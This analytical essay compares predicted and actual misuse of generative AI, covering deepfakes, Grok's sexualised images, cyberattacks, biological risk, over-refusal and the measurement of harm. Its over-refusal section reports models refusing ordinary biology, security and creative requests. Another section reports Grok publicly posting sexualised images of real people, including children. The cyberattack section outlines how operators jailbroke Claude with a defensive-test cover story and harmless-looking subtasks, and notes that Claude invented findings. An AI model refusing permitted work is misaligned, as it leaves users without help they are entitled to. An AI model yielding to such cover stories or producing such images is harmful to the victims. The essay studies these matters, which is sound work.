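AI was much more visible in the next US campaign. By mid-October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found more than 220 ads with AI-generated material, and most had no AI disclosure, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes attack ads featuring defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card.

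The use of AI in campaigns was predicted and is now common, but many of the warnings were not about its most prominent users. Intelligence officials had worried about foreign operatives, while candidates and their political allies paid for the advertisements. Foreign operatives were also active. Ahmed quotes a researcher who points out that the Iranian group that invented seven journalists got some of its articles into legitimate outlets.

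Some have predicted that AI deception would decide an election, but no case has been documented. Counting advertisements can't show whether it happened in the 2026 campaign, because the count doesn't include what voters believed before and after seeing them. Experts told Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, that voters might start to doubt real footage as well as fall for fakes. Such doubt would be even harder to measure.

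The change between the two campaigns is weak evidence that the earlier safeguards had some effect. OpenAI lifted its block on public figures in March 2025, and AI fakes became more common afterwards. But image and video generators also became better and cheaper, other companies had few restrictions, and campaigns could see that voters didn't punish opponents for using AI. The two counts also measure different things, cases worldwide and US advertisements.

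Warnings about misuse can also do harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don’t Panic Yet* argues that a focus on elections can divert attention from other harms of generative AI. CTech reports a British survey in which 94.3 percent of people were very or somewhat concerned about deepfakes, but only 5.7 percent had come across a political one.

### Sexual images of real people and of children

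Anyone who expected image generators to become easier to use could predict that sexual deepfakes would increase, because the abuse was already documented. In 2019, the Dutch company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classified 96 percent as non-consensual pornography.

The number of sexual deepfakes grew quickly. By 2023, a single forum hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people, almost three times as many videos as Deeptrace had found on the whole internet four years earlier. "Nudify" services, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, removed the need for any skill. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, counted more than 24 million visitors to 34 providers in September 2023 alone.

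Specialists in child protection saw the same trend. At workshops that Kelley and colleagues held between March 2024 and January 2025, one specialist said that reports and other work were sometimes growing by a couple of hundred percent a year while resources stagnated. This specialist had also recognised a victim's face in new AI-generated images years after the original abuse, when the victim was already an adult. Another participant's organisation found that offenders were training models on existing abuse images to make new ones.

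Newly generated abuse images also evade one of the main defences. Online platforms find known abuse images by checking digital fingerprints against a shared database, which has no match for a new image.

The big commercial generators had safeguards against sexual images, and these probably prevented some abuse on their own services. But the child-safety specialists mostly saw images from openly available models, and an expert on harassment said attackers were moving to such models as commercial chatbots became stricter. This misuse had been predicted, and it became common and kept growing despite the safeguards because they did not cover the tools abusers preferred.

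### Grok at the turn of 2026

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly from its own X account. On December 31, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the nine days before.

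Three groups estimated how many of the pictures were sexual.

| Who counted | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues, for *The New York Times* | Two AI models sorted 525,000 images, and people checked a selection | At least 41 percent, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 images over 11 days | 65 percent, or about 3 million, were sexualised images of men, women or children |
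| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 images, analysed by early January | 53 percent contained people in minimal attire |

The percentages differ largely because they are based on different definitions. For instance, the Center for Countering Digital Hate included pictures of people in swimwear, and Conger and colleagues counted only women. None of the three could check consent for each picture, so the totals include some consensual images, like Musk's own. But even the lowest estimate is far too high for such images to explain.

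The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which implies more than 23,000 in total. Because that count is small, sampling error alone could put the true total anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) estimated that 2 percent of the images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but that figure includes all images of young people, sexualised or not, and relies on another AI model to judge their age.

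On January 3, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account admitting "lapses in safeguards". X limited image generation to paying users on January 8. About a week later, it barred requests to Grok's X account for pictures of real people in revealing clothes. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on January 15. By then, Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations, and several countries had banned Grok, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily.

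This is the clearest case of a company ignoring a prediction. The abuse had been the most common use of deepfakes since at least 2019, and OpenAI had barred edits to uploaded photographs of children when it launched its own image generator nine months earlier. xAI did not answer questions from Conger and colleagues, so we don't know whether its staff raised the problem before the launch, but the public warnings were enough for the company to expect it. Earlier nudify services worked in private, and few people had predicted that a tool would publish its pictures on a major social network, as Grok did, often in reply to the woman's own post.

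The episode also provides unusually direct evidence that safeguards matter. The number of images fell significantly after the first restriction, and after the second Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it still drew women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Some of the fall may have happened anyway as the fad passed. The first restriction also stopped people who did not pay from making harmless pictures. Grok's app and website continued to make sexual images in private, where outsiders could not count them, so the figures from X may overstate the fall in total harm. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, adds that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok and that the company blocked his organisation's research into it.

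### Cyberattacks

Early assessments of AI as a hacking tool were sceptical. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model was no better than existing tools at finding a way into a network or moving through it. In February 2024, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 offered attackers only "limited, incremental capabilities". Marchal and colleagues also found hardly any cyberattacks in the incident record at the time. These findings described existing models, so later events do not refute them, though it would have been a mistake to treat them as forecasts.

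In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators chose about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and connected Claude to ordinary hacking tools. They told Claude it was working for a security firm on a defensive test and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude then explored the targets' systems, wrote code to exploit weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at four to six important decisions per campaign.

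Only a few of the break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes invented passwords or reported public information as a secret discovery, which slowed the operators down. The refusals Anthropic had trained into Claude failed against the cover story. Account monitoring detected the campaign, but only after it had begun. Anthropic took about ten days to map the operation, closing accounts and warning victims during that time.

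A year later, the UK AI Security Institute tested what the strongest models could do without safeguards. Its test network, Zero Energy, imitates the systems of a well-protected company. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months building the network with a security firm, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness for the model to find.

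AISI underestimated how soon AI models would break into one of its test networks. Its chief executive wrote that his staff had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April.

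The results measure ability rather than misuse. The models faced no active defenders, a setup error gave them some extra access, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that ordinary users face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of getting through at least once. In practice, attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

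Officials had meanwhile made several forecasts about real attacks.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks (NCSC) | January 2024 | January 2026 | Individual cases support it, but they do not establish how much AI added to the total |
| AI will transform attack and defence within months (Five Eyes intelligence alliance) | June 2026 | No fixed date | AI-assisted attacks have risen since September |
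| Britain may face an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months (NCSC) | November 2026 | No fixed date | Too early to judge |
| AI-powered attacks will hit critical infrastructure in Britain within two years (NCSC) | November 2026 | November 2028 | Not yet due |

The second forecast shows how easily one can declare a prediction wrong too soon. On September 22, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) still reported no rise in exploitation to match the surge in known software flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency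 seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The statements describe slightly different things, but anyone who scored the June forecast in early November would have missed attacks that were apparently already under way.

AI-assisted hacking was therefore predicted and is becoming common, but the attacks the NCSC describes are much less impressive than the Zero Energy results. Attackers combine freely available hacking software with cheap open models, or buy access to commercial models from illegal resellers. They exploit old weaknesses, and the NCSC says good basic security would prevent nearly all of what it has seen. The software is also noisy, which makes these attacks easy to detect, so the count might leave out quieter ones.

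Safeguards could explain why criminals have not done to real companies what GPT-6.2 Astra did to Zero Energy, but so could lack of time, and nobody can yet tell the two explanations apart. The model had been on sale for only about two weeks when the institute published its results.

### Biological weapons

Forecasts about biological misuse are mostly about what AI will make possible. In July 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the US Senate there was a substantial risk that within two to three years, a period that ended in July 2026, AI could supply the missing steps for a large-scale biological attack and enable many more people to carry one out.

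Amodei's forecast was partly right, since by 2025 several developers could not rule out that their models would give novices such help. However, a laboratory trial found no significant benefit to novices from mid-2025 models. Amodei predicted a risk that AI would have this ability, so the absence of an attack does not prove him wrong.

In a study published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biology experts to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Only the forecast of when AI would reach that level could be checked, and it was far too late. Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach it until after 2030, but a model had already done so by the time the study appeared.

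The experts also thought that safeguards on AI models, together with screening of synthetic DNA orders, could bring the risk back down to 0.4 percent. Both are now partly in place.

Biological attacks using weapons that AI helped to make were predicted, but they have been rare so far, if any have occurred. None has been publicly documented, and in October 2026 the Belfer Center still treated the first major one as a future event. The closest evidence from company logs consists of ambiguous cases involving working scientists who may have had no harmful intent.

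Three years without such an epidemic is too little evidence to tell whether the safeguards worked or the sceptics were right. If the annual risk were 1.5 percent, the chance of three years without one would be 95.6 percent. If the safeguards had reduced the risk to 0.4 percent, the chance would be 98.8 percent. A reader who initially thought the two estimates equally likely would need about 270 years without an epidemic to consider the lower one twenty times as likely.

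### Misuse that few people predicted

The spam for fake medicines that surprised OpenAI after it launched GPT-3 is the best example of a common and largely unforeseen misuse. Other examples are hard to find, partly because someone has usually predicted almost any given misuse. It is more useful to ask whether the company had planned for a misuse than whether anyone had predicted it. In 2023, a company could have foreseen advertisements by candidates' own allies, but a safeguard against secret foreign propaganda would not stop them.

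Prominent predictions can also distract from ordinary misuse, as they did at OpenAI. Several of the experts who spoke to Kelley and colleagues complained that too much effort went into distant threats. One, who works on violent extremism, admitted to focusing too much on the next few years when present harm was already apparent. These experts work with current victims, which gives them good evidence about present harm and perhaps also a reason to rank it first.

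### The prevention paradox

When a safeguard prevents harm, people may conclude that it was never needed, which is often called the prevention paradox. Any period with little misuse can make both kinds of designer overconfident, because anticipatory designers can credit it to the safeguards and evidence-based designers can cite it as proof that the threat was imaginary.

Suppose 1,000 people a month try to make fake nudes with a generator, and its classifier stops 950 of them. Outsiders see 50 incidents. They would also see 50 if only 50 people tried and the classifier stopped none. If the company removed the classifier, there would be 950 more victims a month in the first case and no more in the second.

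The company can tell the two cases apart from the blocked attempts in its logs. It would have to review a sample of them, because some of the 950 may be harmless requests that the classifier misread. Blocked attempts may also understate how many there would be without the block, because people stop trying once they learn that a request never works.

Outsiders can compare periods before and after a safeguard changes, as with Grok. The comparison is better if the change reaches some users earlier than others, since a passing fad or a news story would affect both groups. For minor misuse, a company could stagger the change deliberately, for instance by applying a new spam filter to a random half of its accounts. It would be unethical to do this for severe misuse, such as by leaving half of users able to make sexual images of children.

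Another option is to compare a protected product with an unprotected one, but the result can be badly misleading if abusers move between them. Suppose two generators have 100 abusers each. The first adds a perfect block, and all of its abusers switch to the second. The first now has none and the second has 200, so the block looks very effective even though the total hasn't changed. A fair comparison has to include the harm across both products. The experts' reports that abusers were turning to open models suggest that this problem matters for sexual images in particular.

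In the 2024 elections, anyone could use cheap fakes (deceptive media made without AI), and no AI company's safeguards applied to them. They therefore give some idea of what people would have done with AI fakes of similar quality. Since cheap fakes did not cause a disaster in those elections, it's unlikely that restrictions on DALL·E 3 were all that prevented one. The argument is weaker for newer generators, which can make convincing video that would once have required a film crew.

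Companies can't wait for enough catastrophes to compare predictions with outcomes, so they can only check the steps that would lead to one. The Zero Energy test does this for hacking by ruling out the explanation that attacks are rare only because the models are incapable. Testing the same models with their safeguards on would give some idea of how much protection the safeguards provide, but it would not show how many capable people want to carry out such an attack.

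## What it costs to guard against harms that do not occur

A safeguard, such as OpenAI's cap on the length of GPT-3's texts, restricts legitimate users whether or not the misuse it targets ever occurs. Jang gave no figures for what users lose to such restrictions when she defended looser image rules. Researchers have since measured how often AI systems refuse harmless requests, but they know much less about what people lose as a result.

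### Harmless prompts that look harmful

To test for over-refusal, researchers write harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and count how many a model refuses. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) traces such tests back to XSTest, a set of 250 handwritten prompts. A later set, OR-Bench, has 80,000. A good test also needs harmful prompts, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones. *OVERT* (2025), a test for image generators, has 4,600 harmless prompts and 1,785 unsafe ones.

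Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 mostly older models with published weights. On OR-Bench, the share of harmless prompts that a model refused ranged from 0.26 to 40.7 percent and was almost unrelated to how often the model gave harmful answers. The Indian model Airavata refused the largest share of harmless prompts but still gave harmful answers to 11.7 percent of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.8 percent of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.16 percent of harmful ones. Some developers therefore face a much milder trade-off between the two errors than others.

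In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues tested 19 newer models on 47 protein-design tasks. They wrote each task in three versions that differed mainly in the protein. The harmless version used an ordinary human protein, and the most sensitive used a toxin or a protein from a dangerous organism. They gave each prompt to each model five times. The table shows the refusal rates of six of the models.

| Model | Harmless version | Most sensitive version |
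|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |

Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and Weidener and colleagues found no accompanying gain in safety. However, Opus 4.6 already refused every request in the most sensitive group, so the test could not have shown a gain there. The newer model may have been harder to fool with disguised requests. It's also debatable whether a model should refuse everything in that group, since one prompt asked for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards a treatment.

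Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since then, so these rates may be out of date. Over-refusal on everyday subjects now seems to be a small problem in at least some products. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal rates in its system card for Claude Fable 5 on topics that its general usage policy covers.

### What users report

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, studied Reddit discussions of refusals by AI tools. In October 2024, they searched communities devoted to six tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney, for words such as "censor", "ban" and "refuse". Of the 5,185 posts they found, they kept the 1,123 that discussed moderation in general or described a blocked creative request. They then randomly chose 130 of those, with 3,839 comments, to analyse in detail. At least two researchers read each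 post.

Users of all six tools gave examples of malicious requests that the tool had blocked, and some were grateful. But users of five tools complained of blocks on harmless requests. One user could not use the word "headshot" when asking for a portrait. Users of all six tools said the filters ignored context, for instance by treating the violence in a fantasy story as a real threat. Copilot's image generator blocked a picture of Batman and Catwoman getting married but drew the wedding of two other comic-book heroes, Nightwing and Starfire. One person waited five months for OpenAI to restore a banned account.

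The study can't show how common these problems are. "Six out of six" means only that somebody complained about each tool, and the search words favoured people with complaints. The study is mainly useful for revealing losses that refusal tests miss. One user became so worried about triggering warnings that they stopped trying ideas and eventually stopped using the image generator, after which a company counting refusals would have recorded none from them.

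Gao and colleagues cite a news report that ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests for images of presidential candidates before the 2024 US election. That number does not show how many requests were attempts at deception and how many were satire, so it could be evidence of a successful safeguard or of needless refusals.

### Google's historical pictures

In early February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to create pictures of people. Users soon found that it produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently would not generate images of white people, according to Gizmodo (2024). Critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke". Google had paused the feature by February 22, as Morris reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (2024).

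The next day, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, not just one ethnicity, when someone asked for football players, for example. But Google had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Over time, the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and had begun to refuse innocuous prompts.

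This episode is a weak argument against anticipatory design in general. Google was trying to avoid unrepresentative pictures, which are not a form of misuse, and Raghavan says other parts of the tuning addressed problems seen in earlier image generators, such as sexual images. It is better evidence that developers should test a correction on cases where it should have no effect. A few prompts about medieval Europe or the German army would probably have been enough. Because Google did not catch the problem before launch, it had to switch off pictures of people for everyone, including users whose requests had worked.

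### Biologists and security staff

Biologists and security professionals are especially likely to have legitimate requests refused because their work overlaps with an attacker's. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine tasks from published research and 46 invented tasks with a concealed hazard. One routine task was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as someone developing an antivenom might. One hazardous task was to help produce a protein described in an attached file, and the agent could discover that the protein was toxic only by analysing the file.

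The researchers tested 16 combinations of model and agent software. These refused between 7 and 74 percent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 percent of the hazardous ones, and nearly all refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. In most cases, the company's filter blocked the request before the model could examine the data. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40 percent of routine tasks and the model declined another 4 percent.

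Filters that react to wording can therefore obstruct honest researchers and still miss a disguised threat. But the test exaggerates the problem, because the routine tasks were full of alarming words and Wintermute and colleagues deliberately kept such words out of the hazardous ones. They also caution that the routine tasks are not perfectly safe, so a strict developer might reasonably refuse some of them.

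Models also refuse legitimate requests from people who defend computer systems. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, examined 2,390 requests from a US contest in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 percent of the requests overall, but 34.3 percent of those for malware analysis and 43.8 percent of those for help in making systems more secure. They refused 21.8 percent of requests in which students said they were authorised, compared with 11.6 percent of the rest. When the researchers removed the claim of authorisation from the requests that contained it, the refusal rate for those requests fell to 13.7 percent. Treating the claim as suspicious is understandable, since an attacker can make it too.

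A more recent example is Claude Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article published soon after the model's launch, reports that it refused nearly all of the biology and cybersecurity questions from one independent tester, Vals AI. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the model's overall score fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent, but its score on a graduate-level science test fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent. An average over all users can therefore barely change even when one profession finds the product almost useless. Anthropic's apps passed blocked requests to a weaker model, but developers who built their own software on Fable 5 got no answer to those requests unless they had turned on this fallback.

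Refusals are more disruptive when an agent does a long job by itself, because one refusal can stop the whole job. If a filter wrongly blocked 5 percent of steps at random, a 20-step analysis would finish only 36 percent of the time.

These rates still do not measure lost research. The tests cannot distinguish a biologist who rephrases a failed request and loses a minute from one who abandons a line of work that would have led to a drug. As of August 2026, after loosening its biology filter, Anthropic still said that Fable 5 wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, which suggests that the loss was more than an occasional annoyance.

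Verified access addresses the students' problem because the company checks who someone is instead of relying on what they type, but not everyone qualifies. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers, and offers fewer restrictions to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. Anthropic's programme for security professionals has had three levels of access since October 2026, but independent researchers can get only one of them, for defensive work. University laboratories may therefore soon get back more of what they lost than self-employed researchers do, possibly most of it.

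### Attention to dramatic threats

Needless safeguards may also take staff away from common abuses, as OpenAI's early focus on propaganda probably did.

Anthropic's documents contain a more recent hint. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Those safeguards proved very hard to break. The model's system card reports that Fable 5 responded worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and had room for improvement in some areas of child safety.

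These facts may not be connected, because Anthropic does not say that the staff came from teams working on self-harm or child safety, and a change in training could have caused the decline. The company also says it largely fixed these problems in its own app by changing the model's standing instructions.

Al Hasan and Biswas measure uneven protection better, though in smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3 percent of harmless prompts about Jewish people. An earlier version refused to answer a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Models were much worse at resisting attacks on disabled people, and Airavata gave harmful answers to 9 percent of hostile prompts about mental disability. These results show that protection doesn't always match need, but they don't show that developers neglected one group because they were busy with another.

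The evidence that companies misallocate effort is suggestive at best. A stronger test would compare the staff time a company spends guarding against each type of misuse with the harm that type causes.

### Where blocked users go

A refusal prevents little harm if the user can get the same help elsewhere. Weidener and colleagues tested this possibility by giving several models 15 plainly harmful biology prompts, five times each. GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and all four Claude models refused every time. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once in 75 attempts. Someone Claude refuses can therefore easily find a model that will answer, although the researchers did not check whether the answers would have worked.

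It is less clear how many blocked users switch. The operator of the chikungunya platform and some makers of sexual images did, but those cases do not show how common switching is. Campbell and colleagues argue that attackers can use models without safeguards while defenders put up with refusals, but they did not measure what attackers use.

When blocked users can switch to another chatbot, a safeguard prevents less misuse, but it also burdens legitimate users less. A novelist may lose only a few minutes by taking a violent scene elsewhere. A fraudster can switch just as quickly, and the first company can then no longer monitor what the fraudster does. Blocking is much more useful when the alternatives are less capable. For instance, Fable 5's safeguards can still hinder an attacker who switches to a weaker model, if the task needs Fable 5's abilities.

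### A hundred blocked for each one caught

When misuse is rarer than in the DALL·E 3 example, false alarms can outnumber correct detections by far more, even with a much more accurate classifier. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 95 percent of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of legitimate ones. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches 95 of them. It also blocks about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 legitimate requests, or about 105 for each harmful request it catches.

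The next table shows how this number changes if one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Legitimate requests blocked per harmful one stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 105 |
| The classifier catches every harmful request | 100 |
| The false-alarm rate falls by half, to 0.05% | 53 |
| One request in 10,000 is harmful | 11 |
| One request in a million is harmful | 1,053 |
| Half of the blocked attackers get the same help elsewhere | 211 |

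Reducing false alarms improves the ratio of true to false alarms a lot, while catching the last few harmful requests hardly changes it. The rarity of the misuse affects the ratio most, and is also what a company knows least about when nobody has attempted it yet.

Defenders of strict safeguards reply that preventing some harms justifies a ratio of 105 to 1, or a much worse one. Anthropic used this argument for Fable 5's broad biology block. Blocking harmless requests also creates a safety margin. Anthropic explains that many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, so with a wide margin, a user who gets past the classifier may reach only something harmless that the company had blocked as a precaution.

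Whether a classifier is worth having depends on how much a blocked legitimate request costs and how much harm a malicious one would do on average if it got through. If the classifier blocks 105 legitimate requests for each harmful one it stops, and each false alarm costs a user $1 in wasted time, it is worth having when the average harmful request would have done more than $105 of damage. Cloned-voice fraud could easily exceed that. If one attempt in five succeeded and took $5,000, the average damage would be $1,000 per attempt. A fake restaurant review would probably do less than $105 of damage.

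Suppose that, in biology, each false alarm costs a researcher $50 and a successful attack would do $100 billion of damage. The classifier would then be worth using if more than about one in 19 million of the harmful requests it stops would otherwise have led to an attack. An estimated chance of one in a million would therefore justify using it, but one in a billion would not.

Companies can still make the choice easier by reducing false alarms. When Anthropic refined its classifier, biology-related diversions fell by 85 percent. If false alarms in the example fell by the same percentage and detection stayed the same, the ratio would fall from 105 to about 16.

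The effect of false alarms also depends on who gets them. If the 10,000 blocked requests came from 10,000 different people, each would have to rephrase one question. If they all came from 100 biologists, each would have 100 requests blocked, and many would probably give up on the product.

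## How the harm from misuse is measured

To decide whether stopping one fraudster justifies blocking 105 honest users, a company needs an estimate of the harm the fraudster would have done. But most of its figures measure attempts at misuse or later steps that come before any harm.

In a cloned-voice fraud, a criminal asks a speech generator to voice a plea for bail money, gets a convincing recording and plays it to a parent, who may pay. Different organisations can count different steps in this process.

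| Link | What someone can count | Who can count it | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Requests for such a plea, including blocked ones | The generator's developer | Requests that look honest, and criminals who use other generators |
| Output | Convincing recordings | The developer, by checking a sample | Whether anyone used them |
| Spread | Calls, or views and shares of an image | Phone companies and social networks | Whether anyone believed them |
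| Injury | Victims and money lost | Banks, police forces and survey researchers | Unreported losses, and whether AI made a difference |

A safeguard can work well at one stage of misuse and have little effect on the next. Suppose criminals obtain 3,000 convincing recordings in a month, use 600 of them in calls, and persuade 30 parents to pay $5,000 each. A new classifier then cuts the number of recordings to 1,500. The developer can truthfully report a 50 percent reduction, but the criminals still have more recordings than they need and may still take the same $150,000. Anthropic's risk score for banned accounts has a similar limitation because it depends mostly on the attempt.

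A safeguard's measured effect also depends on whether researchers count videos or victims. The 43,000 sexual deepfake videos that one forum hosted in 2023 depicted 3,800 people, or about 11 videos per person. If a safeguard cut that to five videos per person, the number of videos would fall by more than half, but the number of victims would stay the same.

### Harm per use

Mengesha and colleagues adapted a method from epidemiology to work out whether a rise in reports of harm reflects a greater willingness to report, wider use of AI or more dangerous uses. For each of two periods, they separately estimate harm and exposure, which is the number of people, uses or outputs through which the harm could occur. They then divide harm by exposure to get a harm rate.

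The analyst begins with a monitoring question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. One such question is how many US residents exposed to online investment scams with AI-generated media lose money each year. Measuring how many scam attempts succeed would give a different rate for the same crimes.

The best evidence for either estimate is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as the crash reports that US regulators require from operators of self-driving cars. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources, using incident databases to set a minimum for the harm. If these sources are too weak, experts can suggest a plausible range. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate if that range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree. They have only as much confidence in the final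 result as in the weaker of the two estimates.

The two trends together place the harm in one of four categories.

| Category | Exposure | Harm rate | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or steady | Rising | Urgent investigation and possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or steady | Continued monitoring in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or steady | Protection for the people still affected |
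| Receding | Falling or steady | Falling | Possibly nothing further |

A hypothetical example shows what the method can and cannot correct. A voice generator grows from 10 million to 60 million users in a year, while fraud reports rise from 100 to 300.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 60 million |
| Reported frauds | 100 | 300 |
| Reported frauds per million users | 10 | 5 |
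| Share of frauds that victims report | 20% | 10% |
| Actual frauds | 500 | 3,000 |
| Actual frauds per million users | 50 | 50 |

The number of victims rose sixfold while the rate of fraud stayed the same, so a newspaper would be wrong to write that fraud had tripled, and the company would be wrong to reply that its product had become twice as safe. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than absolute figures because a constant bias cancels out. If victims had reported 20 percent of frauds in both years, the true rate would indeed have halved. But the share of frauds reported can change quickly, for instance when journalists lose interest in a crime they covered a year earlier.

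### A trial run with chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tested their method on a malfunction. They tried to estimate how many conversations involved a chatbot encouraging or failing to discourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm when an American user sought support. The databases had little useful data, so the researchers combined estimates of chatbot use with two sets of figures from OpenAI. One was the share of weekly users (about 0.15 percent) whose conversations explicitly indicated possible suicidal planning or intent. The other compared how often successive models responded badly in difficult conversations of this kind.

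The estimated number of such conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and the number of harmful ones rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The harm rate therefore fell from 60 to 33 percent while total harm grew, which puts the case in the "mitigating" category. After allowing for uncertainty, "mitigating" has a weight of 58.6 percent and "escalating" 9.8 percent, and the remaining 31.6 percent is unclassified.

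The fall in the rate is essentially OpenAI's own result applied to every chatbot, because Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's percentages. Annual totals also hide changes within a year. Mengesha and colleagues put the share of bad responses at 60 percent until July 2025 and at 8 percent from October. On their assumptions, there were about 130,000 harmful conversations in January 2024 and roughly as many in December 2025, when chatbots had seven times as many users, but the number was much higher in between.

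Harm relative to exposure is harder to measure for misuse than for self-driving car crashes, because attackers do not identify themselves and most failed attacks go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify either deepfake investment scams or AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms. They could classify cloned-voice fraud only by using the general population as the exposure, rather than the people criminals had targeted. For self-driving cars, which have compulsory crash reports and published mileage, they could show that recorded crashes nearly doubled in a year while crashes per million miles fell from about nine to about five.

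### Sampling what a system produces

Researchers can also measure how common a harm is by having people check a random sample and scaling up the result, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate did with 20,000 of Grok's images. This method, called prevalence sampling, needs no reports from victims. It works well when the harm is common, but if only one image in 100,000 broke a rule, a random sample of 20,000 would probably contain no violations.

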